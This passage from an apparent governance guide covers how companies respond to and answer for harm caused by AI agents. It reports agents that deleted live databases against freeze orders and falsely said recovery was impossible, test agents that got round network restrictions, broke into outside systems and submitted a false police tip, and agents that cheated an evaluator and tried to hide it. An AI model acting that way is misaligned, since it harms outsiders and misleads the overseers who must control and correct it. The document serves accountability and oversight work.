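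These are good reasons to collect less personal data and to delete routine text early. For example, the full reasoning behind a £12 refund is probably not worth keeping for six years. But the same reasons are much weaker grounds for keeping no log or minutes. The customer would still have the agent's email, the payment company would still have its records, and the supplier might have a copy of the conversation. Only the company would have no account of its own. It also couldn't find the other 35 customers affected by the same mistake, or show that its staff had stopped the agent.

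Records of payments, irreversible actions, approvals, stops and board decisions should last as long as someone could reasonably dispute them. The company should set these retention periods before the agent starts work and have software apply them to every case. A judge is likely to accept that an entry was deleted under a schedule the company adopted in March, but the company would find it much harder to explain why an engineer deleted the same entry by hand in June, a week after the customer complained.

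## What to do and preserve after the harm

A company that rushes to repair harm from an AI agent can destroy the evidence of what happened. The table gives an order for the work, though several steps overlap.

| When | Step | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Stop the agent, or the part of it doing harm | The agent's owner or the duty manager | Time of the alarm, who acted, the agent's last action |
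| First hour | Copy the evidence and suspend routine deletion | Head of security | What staff copied, when, and a hash of each file |
| First day | Find everyone affected | Head of the business area | The search staff used and the number it found |
| First day | Tell the board | The responsible senior manager | A dated note of what is known, unknown and under way |
| Within the legal deadlines | Notify regulators, customers, suppliers and insurers | Chief lawyer | Each notice, and the reason for any decision not to send one |
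| First week | Appoint an investigator | The senior manager, or independent directors if managers are in question | The investigator's scope and any conflicts of interest |
| First weeks | Compensate people | Head of the business area | The formula and each payment |
| Following weeks | Correct the causes | The senior manager, who names an owner for each fix | Test results |
| After the tests | Restart the agent, narrow its mandate or retire it | An executive senior to the agent's owner | A signed decision and a new mandate |

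One employee should keep a timeline from the first alarm, noting what people knew at each point and who decided what.

### Stopping an agent that customers depend on

Suppose a call-centre supervisor at the energy supplier from the earlier example notices at 9 a.m. on a Monday that the agent is cancelling payment plans for customers who have paid on time. The agent takes about 500 actions an hour, and 30 of them change payment plans. If each action takes a person four minutes, the supplier would need about 33 people to do all of the agent's work by hand, but only two to handle the changes to payment plans. The owner can withdraw the agent's access to payment plans and leave it answering questions.

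A partial stop makes sense only if staff know which actions are doing harm and can block them from outside the agent. If an attacker may have taken control of the agent, or nobody knows how far the fault extends, the owner should stop it completely and accept the backlog of work. If part of the agent keeps running, the owner should record the reason in the timeline, because someone will ask about it if that part fails too.

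### Repairing the damage without losing the evidence

Staff should disable the agent's logins without deleting its account. They should copy the action log, the prompt, the model version, the agent's permissions at that moment, the data it read and their own messages about the incident. The supplier may delete its records within weeks, so the company should ask it in writing that same day to keep them.

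Restoring lost data can also erase evidence. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite his order to freeze changes. According to the agent's messages, the database couldn't be rolled back, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. However, The Stack quotes a warning that a Replit rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context". A company that rolled back immediately might therefore lose its record of ordering the freeze. It should export the conversation first, unless the delay would cause serious harm.

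Lemkin complained that the agent "ignores all orders". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database, which "should never be possible". Both accounts can be true, since the agent disobeyed an instruction and the platform let it reach live data. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

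To work out how much each failure contributed, an investigator would need the command the agent ran, the login it used and the details of the freeze. If the freeze was only an instruction in the chat, nothing protected the database if the agent ignored it.

### Finding everyone affected

Usually only a small share of the people affected complain. At the energy supplier, 14 customers have complained by Monday morning. According to the log, the cancellations began after 6 p.m. on Friday, 63 hours earlier. The agent has made 1,890 changes to payment plans since then. Checking them all at four minutes each takes 126 hours, or three days for six people. They should start with customers whose next payment is due that week. They eventually find 212 wrong cancellations.

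The repair can harm people too. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes restoring a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Some of PocketOS's newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment company was still billing them. Staff would find these customers only by comparing the database with the payment company's records.

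### Reporting before the facts are certain

The legal deadlines may expire before anyone knows the cause. A company that reports early might alarm people unnecessarily or admit to a fault it didn't have. It can reduce both risks by reporting what it has observed and leaving the cause open. The energy supplier could write on Monday:

> At 9.10 this morning we stopped our AI agent from changing payment plans. It had changed 1,890 plans since Friday evening, and some of those changes were wrong. We don't yet know how many, or why. We will write again by 5 p.m. tomorrow.

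If the number of errors turns out to be 212, this notice will still be accurate. If the supplier had instead reported "14 affected customers", it would seem to have hidden the other 198.

The senior manager should send the board the same facts that day. Boeing's chief executive waited a week after the first 737 MAX crash and then assured directors that the fleet was safe. Directors don't need to know the cause on the first day, but they should ask whether the harm has stopped, whether the evidence has been preserved, and whether anyone who may be at fault is running the response.

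Claims that data is permanently lost deserve particular caution. Lemkin's agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the agent had destroyed his recent backups, but his hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the backups had only looked unavailable. In a third case, described below, Amazon found a backup that its customer couldn't see.

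Recovery isn't always possible. Another Railway customer lost data on 13 April 2026, and an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent. Until the supplier has searched its own systems, a company should write "we can't currently reach the data".

A mistaken first account can last for years. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

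### Notifying insurers

An agent's mistake may fall under several insurance policies, including cyber, professional liability, general liability and directors' liability. Policies for directors and professionals usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened. Many also let the company give notice of circumstances that could lead to a claim. If a claim follows, it counts under the policy in force when the company gave notice.

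Suppose an agent harms customers in October, the directors' insurance policy renews on 1 January with a new AI exclusion, and shareholders sue in March. The old policy may pay if the company gave proper notice in December, but the new exclusion may apply if it waited for the lawsuit. Insurers can reject late or vague notices, so the notice should identify the agent, the dates, the harm and the people who might claim.

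These exclusions are already appearing. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability that extends to any actual or alleged use of AI. Wording that broad could exclude a Caremark claim about failing to oversee an agent, even if the directors never used AI themselves. The directors could then have to pay a settlement themselves. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement over the 737 MAX, and Delaware law generally stops a company from reimbursing directors for a settlement they owe to the company itself.

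Before each insurance renewal, directors should read the policy's definition of AI and the words that link AI to the loss. An exclusion for text written by generative AI may leave most of an agent's actions covered, while an exclusion for anything "arising out of" AI may leave very few covered. In the UK, FCA rules forbid insurance against the regulator's fines, though a policy can still pay an executive's legal costs.

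Many insurance policies forbid the company to admit liability or settle a claim without the insurer's consent, which can delay compensation. The energy supplier should restore the 212 plans at once and refund any charges it wrongly took, telling the insurer as it does so. It can then ask the insurer to approve one compensation formula for everyone, such as bank charges plus £50, so that customers don't wait for 212 separate decisions.

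### Who should investigate

Internal staff know the systems and can start immediately. Outsiders are slower and more expensive, and they may not be fully independent because the company pays them. For a small loss with an obvious cause, internal audit is usually enough.

An internal investigation isn't enough when senior managers' own conduct is in question. If the energy supplier's operations director approved the agent after a warning about payment plans, the engineers who report to that director may hesitate to mention the warning. The company can divide the work between its engineers and an outside firm. The engineers reconstruct the agent's actions straight away, using read-only copies of the evidence. Directors who had no part in the decision hire the outside firm to examine who approved the agent and who received the warning. The operations director should give evidence and may correct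 factual errors, but shouldn't choose the firm, set its scope or edit its conclusions. A law firm that advised on the launch wouldn't be independent.

An investigation can also become an excuse for not answering questions. *The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026) describes the Danish regulator's findings on money laundering at Danske Bank. The bank had documented its decisions so poorly that its directors couldn't answer some of the regulator's questions and cited the need for further internal investigations. Shabad argues that regulators escalate cases when they find a company's answers superficial or evasive.

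He would also test whether a leader could defend a three-year-old decision without any documents. That seems too strict, because it rewards a good memory or a confident manner. Leaders should be able to explain the decision with the documents in front of them, and say which questions remain open and when they expect answers.

### Separating the causes

The best-documented deletion of 2026 was a small one at DataTalks.Club, an online course platform run by Alexey Grigorev. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) recounts hour by hour how a Claude Code agent deleted two and a half years of students' work on 26 February.

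The agent was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems according to a file that lists what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform began building copies of systems he already had. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file to the new computer. The agent replaced the new file with the old one and said it would run a command to destroy everything Terraform had created. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. But the old file listed the live platform, so the command destroyed that too.

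| Possible cause | How to investigate it | What happened here |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Run the same task many times on a copy and count the mistakes | The agent swapped the files and chose a command that deleted far too much |
| Excessive permission | Check what the agent's login could do at the time | It could destroy live systems |
| Bad or missing data | Examine copies of what the agent read | The list of existing systems was on another computer |
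| Attack | Look for unfamiliar logins, or instructions hidden in emails and documents | Grigorev reports no sign of one |
| Human approval | Find out what the person saw and how long they had | He saw the plan but didn't know the agent had swapped the files |

Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a "small setup mistake on a new laptop". The database would probably have survived without that mistake, but also if the agent had chosen a different command or lacked the power to carry it out. The agent had also advised Grigorev to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

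Amazon restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. By then Grigorev had moved the file to shared storage, switched on protection against deletion and set up separate backups. Software now restores Amazon's nightly backup every day to check that it works. Protection against deletion is probably the most valuable of these fixes, because it makes the database much harder for an agent to delete if somebody misplaces a file again.

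It also helps to separate a hidden fault from the event that exposed it. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces a 12 November outage that disrupted email around the world to a defect in Windows and three conditions that triggered it, including planned maintenance and peak traffic. Together, these conditions would normally have been harmless. At PocketOS, the hidden fault was a software password that Crane had created to manage web addresses but that could also delete live data. It did no harm until the agent ran into a login problem, found the password in an unrelated file and used it.

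Crane published what he called the agent's written confession. According to that text, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy. Like any explanation from a model, this is a lead to check against the log. If the log showed that the agent had already looked up the database and found it was live, the claim that it guessed would be false.

### AI error or user error at Amazon

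In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and Amazon's reply. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Staff also described a second outage involving a different Amazon AI tool.

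Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer enquiries. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false".

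The two accounts of the December outage disagree less than they seem to. An engineer could have had too much access, and Kiro could have used that access badly. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. That's true of the permissions, but it leaves open whether an engineer working by hand would have deleted the environment. The following evidence would help to settle the cause:

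- **The engineer's instruction and Kiro's plan.** These would show whether the engineer asked for a deletion or Kiro proposed it.
- **The authorisation record.** It would show whether Kiro asked before deleting, what the engineer saw, and who had changed the default if it didn't ask.
- **The access rules.** According to the Financial Times, such changes would normally need a second person's approval, but these didn't. Investigators would need to know who had allowed that.
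- **A comparison on a copy of the system.** Amazon could give the same task to Kiro and to several engineers, and count how often each chose to delete the environment.

Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears the agent, but the newspaper's sources were anonymous. The safeguards Amazon added afterwards, including mandatory peer review, are consistent with its claim of user error, because a second reviewer could catch a person's mistake or an agent's, although The Decoder considers them hard to reconcile with that claim. Amazon was responsible for both the access rules and the tool, so blaming the user doesn't show that the company was in control.

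### When the last person to approve gets the blame

An approval record names a person, so that person is easy to blame. Suppose a clerk at the energy supplier approved a credit of £6,000 that should have been £60. The investigator should find out how many requests the clerk handled that day, how long each one took, and whether the screen showed the customer's usual bill. They could also add the same request to the queues of 20 other reviewers, with no real payment attached. If 17 of them approved it, replacing the clerk would achieve very little, and the supplier would need a better screen, fewer requests per reviewer or a limit on credits. If only one approved it, the investigator should look more closely at the clerk's own work.

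Companies can blame suppliers too quickly as well. Crane wrote that Railway's passwords couldn't be limited to particular tasks or systems. Abdelwahab replied that more limited ones existed, but conceded that Railway hadn't made it clear which to choose. He also confirmed Crane's main complaint, that a single request from software deleted data immediately, while people using Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, records that deletions requested by software can now also be undone for 48 hours, and gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason. The customer who lost data on 13 April had used the same kind of request, so a review of that loss might have led Railway to make the change before the PocketOS deletion.

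### Deciding whether to restart

The executive who approves a restart should be senior to the agent's owner, who may be keen to move on from the failure. The executive needs to know which causes the company has corrected, how it tested the corrections, and what would limit the harm if the diagnosis were wrong. If nobody has found the cause, the executive should allow a restart only with limits that would make a repeat tolerable. The company should also consider retiring the agent, particularly if staff have managed well without it.

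Suppose the energy supplier finds that a software update on Friday evening swapped days and months in its payment records. A payment made on 3 November looked like one from 11 March, so the agent concluded that the customer had stopped paying. The supplier corrects the dates and reruns the agent on the 212 wrong cancellations and 200 correct ones. The agent handles all of them correctly. This is good evidence that the supplier has fixed this fault, but it doesn't rule out other faults.

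The operations director approved the agent despite a warning, so the chief executive decides whether to restart it. The agent restarts, but staff must approve every cancellation. There are about 90 a day, which takes one reviewer six hours to check. After four days the reviewer has checked more than 300 without finding an error, so the true error rate is probably below 1%. That could still mean nearly one wrong cancellation a day. The chief executive lets the agent cancel plans without approval again, but each cancellation now takes effect only after seven days. The customer gets a message with a phone number to call if the cancellation is wrong.

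## When the company that must answer is an AI developer

A company that rents its agent can often trace a failure partly to its supplier, but a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI is its own supplier. It trains the model, uses agents built on that model in its own business, and tests them before they go on sale, so it can harm outsiders without selling anything. The EU's new product liability rules probably wouldn't cover harm from such tests, because they apply only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service.

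In some ways a developer is better placed to show control. It can keep a transcript of every run, rerun the exact version of the model that caused the harm, and retrain it. A bank that rents its agent may not be able to do any of these. But a developer runs its agents at a scale that makes the transcripts very hard to search, as both companies found in 2026.

### Tests that reached real organisations

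Developers test how well their models can hack to learn how dangerous the models would be if misused. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

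Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for the research group METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

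Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but it's a small test. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time, and Anthropic designed this search after it knew about these four. Planting a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of how many the search misses.

OpenAI also noticed its problem late. According to a UN scientific panel's account, summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents got round network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and tests between May and July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using, but the agents built a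 new one within days of the tests restarting. By October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 groups about its agents' activity, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026).

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access and tested it without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers knew the scope but relied on the model to infer it. The institute hadn't told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

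### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

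The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent it. Police officials then met Anthropic's representatives.

Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of conduct:

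- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

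The police took the matter more seriously, calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". According to Fortune, they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and demanded that technology companies take all necessary steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The Trump administration also warned AI companies to secure their systems.

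Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It said it was changing its training to make such conduct less likely.

### What Anthropic's account shows about control

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the tip. The police hadn't noticed it, so the company could probably have kept quiet. It searched its own records, told the people affected, published a report and stopped the activity. A court or regulator would normally count all of that in a company's favour.

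But Anthropic's controls didn't limit the harm. The tip did no damage because the police website treated it as spam. If the website had forwarded it, detectives might have spent days on a false lead, or questioned someone, before Anthropic contacted them.

The 81 days could reflect slow detection, slow reporting or both. If an employee first read the transcript on 5 October, Anthropic reported the tip within two days but took 11 weeks to find it. If someone read it in August, the company found it fairly quickly and then waited to report it. Waiting would be worse for its managers, because they would have known about a false statement in a murder case and left it uncorrected. A dated record of the first review would show how much of the delay came before it and how much came after.

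The controls Anthropic added over the summer might not have caught the tip either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible response to the July disclosures. But Haiku's task required it to work on real web pages, so its internet access was expected, and filling in a form isn't an escape. Knight Capital made a similar mistake after its 2011 accident, when it repaired the failed system without asking what else could go wrong in the same way.

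The change in training may have the same weakness. Anthropic attributes most of the conduct to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, since Claude seems to have faced no obstacle. A simpler control would have been software outside the model that blocked form submissions on all but a list of test websites.

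Suspending internet access is a strong measure because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Press reports differ on when the suspension will end. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that it will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic can't reliably control its AI agents", 2026) reports that it will last until Anthropic is confident of control. The first condition can't be met because nobody can guarantee control, and the second is too vague to test.

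A board could instead ask for a measured rate of improper submissions. If Anthropic ran 3,000 tasks on copies of real websites without one improper submission, the true rate would probably be below about 0.1%. But a million tasks could still produce up to about 1,000 improper submissions, so the company would need the external block as well. It would also have to decide what to do about agents in everyday internal use, which a suspension of evaluations doesn't cover.

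Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, which it said was at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but they make it hard for outsiders to check the claim of minimal impact. The public can best judge the case of the police tip, and there the police disagreed with Anthropic about how much it mattered. An independent reviewer could contact the other organisations in confidence and report whether they agree that the impact was minimal. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it planned to have METR review the earlier incidents, which it called a failure of operational security as well as of the models' alignment.

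### Who oversees safety at board level

The companies behind Claude and ChatGPT are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors owe the same duty of oversight as Boeing's directors, and must also balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. Both companies have disclosed serious incidents, so their directors would struggle to argue that they had no warning if another occurred.

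Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the filing gives the power to elect most of the board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost all other matters, one share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

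The trust can therefore choose directors who don't depend on shareholders for their seats, which protects a director who wants to delay a profitable model. But electing directors is a slow way to deal with an agent that is already misbehaving, so the arrangement's effectiveness depends on the reports those directors get and the people they have authorised to stop a test. Public shareholders will have almost no power to replace directors who neglect these safeguards.

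OpenAI gives a board committee power over releases. In *An update on our safety and security practices* (2024), it said its Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a company controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The committee became part of the Foundation. Under conditions agreed with Delaware's attorney general, it can require safety measures, including halting a release. The conditions also let its chair attend the company's board meetings, but not sit on that board. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

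These powers look stronger on paper than Anthropic's. Critics doubt that OpenAI's directors will use them, partly because most members of the Foundation's board also joined the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen argued in 2025 that the non-profit's control was illusory because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

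In November 2026, critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. They accused it of contradicting itself by warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

The power to halt releases wouldn't have prevented the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI's agents caused harm during training and testing, and Haiku was already on sale when it sent the tip. Each board could require approval for tests that give a model live internet access, and ask to hear within a day if an agent reaches an outsider's system.

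Outside evaluators may help directors find problems that managers have missed or played down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such evaluators permanent access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. Evaluators should therefore be able to take a warning straight to the board, with a deadline for a written answer.

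### Duties under state law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose duties directly on developers of the most advanced models. The heaviest duties in California and New York fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Register with the state; publish a safety framework and follow it |
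| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, state regulators will mostly have to rely on what developers publish and report.

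SB 53 covers some harm that occurs before a sale. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. It must give employees a way to report dangers anonymously, and share those reports and its responses with its directors at least quarterly, excluding any director the report accuses. A director who receives such a report has a dated warning and would need to respond to it.

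The false tip almost certainly didn't have to be reported under SB 53. The Act limits critical safety incidents to four kinds:

- theft of a model or tampering with it that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

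Nobody was hurt in Philadelphia, and the tip didn't deceive Anthropic. OpenAI's incident is a harder case, because its agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether their conduct materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deadlines also start only when the company discovers or identifies the incident. If Anthropic had owed California a report about the July tip, and had discovered the tip on 5 October, the report would have been due on 20 October, three months after the event. A developer that searches its transcripts less often can therefore report later. Regulators could reduce that advantage by asking how often each developer searches and how many planted incidents it finds.

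These duties may soon grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and they would not override stronger state laws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The accord covers AI in general, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence". On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

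The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before those standards are due. Choosing early may make sense, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company works, but a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review of its policies. The board should make sure the auditor can read transcripts, test the controls and report to directors without managers editing the findings. In the Philadelphia case, a useful audit would have tested whether an agent could submit a form on a live website and measured how long staff took to notice.

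The accord sets no fines because it's voluntary. But a company that publicly promises an independent audit and doesn't carry one out could still face a claim that it misled customers or investors. It could also face questions from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which treats a broken public promise as a possible deceptive practice.

### The FTC's demands for documents and testimony

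The FTC was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI when they disclosed their autumn incidents. The agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It had opened the inquiry that summer and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

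Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC hasn't announced a finding against either company, and a subpoena isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

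The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a law written for AI. It could compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what its engineers told each other. If OpenAI's managers described its test environments as secure in June, the FTC could ask whether they knew about the traffic that engineers had seen in May. Testimony matters because documents may show that a warning existed without showing who read it.

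The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind. It can seek an order requiring the company to change its conduct and submit to outside assessments, typically for 20 years. Penalties for breaking that order can exceed $50,000 per violation, so the total could be large for a company whose agents repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

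## Judging the evidence: the same loss at two firms

Two invented online retailers, Firm A and Firm B, rent the same refund agent from the same supplier. The agent makes 2,400 decisions a day at each firm, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. About 0.5% of them lead to a wrong payment, which costs £65 on average, so each firm normally loses about £780 a day.

On Tuesday 14 September 2027 the supplier updates the model without telling either firm, and the error rate rises to 12%. By 7 p.m. each firm has made 288 wrong payments and lost £18,720.

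Staff at Firm A check 200 decisions every evening. They usually find about one error, and the firm's rule is to stop the agent if they find five or more. On Tuesday they find 24. The alarm goes to the agent's owner, who stops it at 9.20 p.m. Nobody at Firm B checks decisions, but a customer emails to ask why she was refunded for shoes she kept. The support worker who reads the email mentions it to an engineer, who looks at a few other payments and switches the agent off, also at 9.20 p.m.

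| Evidence | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules before the update | A mandate dated 1 March, with the daily check and the limit of five errors | The supplier's brochure, and a policy that "staff monitor the agent" |
| Earlier results | 197 daily samples | None |
| Earlier stops | One false alarm in May and a rehearsal in June | None |
| What revealed the fault | 24 errors in the sample | A customer's email |
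| Who stopped the agent | The owner, under the mandate | An engineer, on his own initiative |
| First estimate of the damage | Roughly 200 to 400 wrong payments | Unknown until staff recheck Tuesday's decisions |

Firm A can show that it would have stopped the agent that evening even if no customer had complained. At an error rate of 12%, the chance of finding fewer than five errors in 200 decisions is less than one in a million.

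Firm B's engineer acted well, but the firm was lucky that a customer reported the mistake, and it can't claim credit for that. People who receive money by mistake don't always mention it. If one in 1,000 of them does, there is a 75% chance that none of the 288 will write in on the first day. On average the agent would run for about four days before anyone complained, and the firm would lose about £75,000.

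### A larger loss, and a policy that nobody used

Firm C has the same controls as Firm A but ten times as many claims. The same update costs it £187,200 before the agent's owner stops the agent that evening. Firm C has lost ten times as much as Firm B but has much better evidence of control.

Given the size of the loss, it is fair to ask whether one check a day was enough. If Firm C had checked its 200 decisions throughout the day, staff would on average have found the fifth error after about 42 checks, when the firm had lost about £39,000. The board may have considered this and accepted a possible loss of £200,000 a day to save on staff. If nobody had worked out that figure, the control still operated as intended, but Firm C can't show that anyone had decided it was sufficient.

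Firm D has the best policy of the four. It requires staff to check 400 decisions a day, and it names the owner and a deputy. But the clerk who did the checking changed jobs in June and nobody replaced her. On 14 September Firm D loses £18,720, and the problem ends when a customer complains. The policy may leave Firm D in a worse position than Firm B, because it proves that Firm D knew what to check and let the checking lapse.

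### Five questions

Changing one fact at a time in Firm A's file shows what its case depends on.

| Question | How Firm A could have failed | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Did the control exist before the harm? | It wrote the five-error rule on 15 September | A dated mandate and earlier results |
| Did it bear on this cause? | The update made the agent send customers' addresses to strangers, but staff checked only payments | A comparison of the fault with what staff checked |
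| Did it operate? | Staff stopped checking in June | Each day's result and the cases behind it |
| Did warnings reach someone able to act? | The alarm went to a clerk who couldn't stop the agent | When it arrived, and that person's powers |
| Did that person act? | The owner let the agent run on Wednesday to clear the queue | The time of the stop and the agent's last action |

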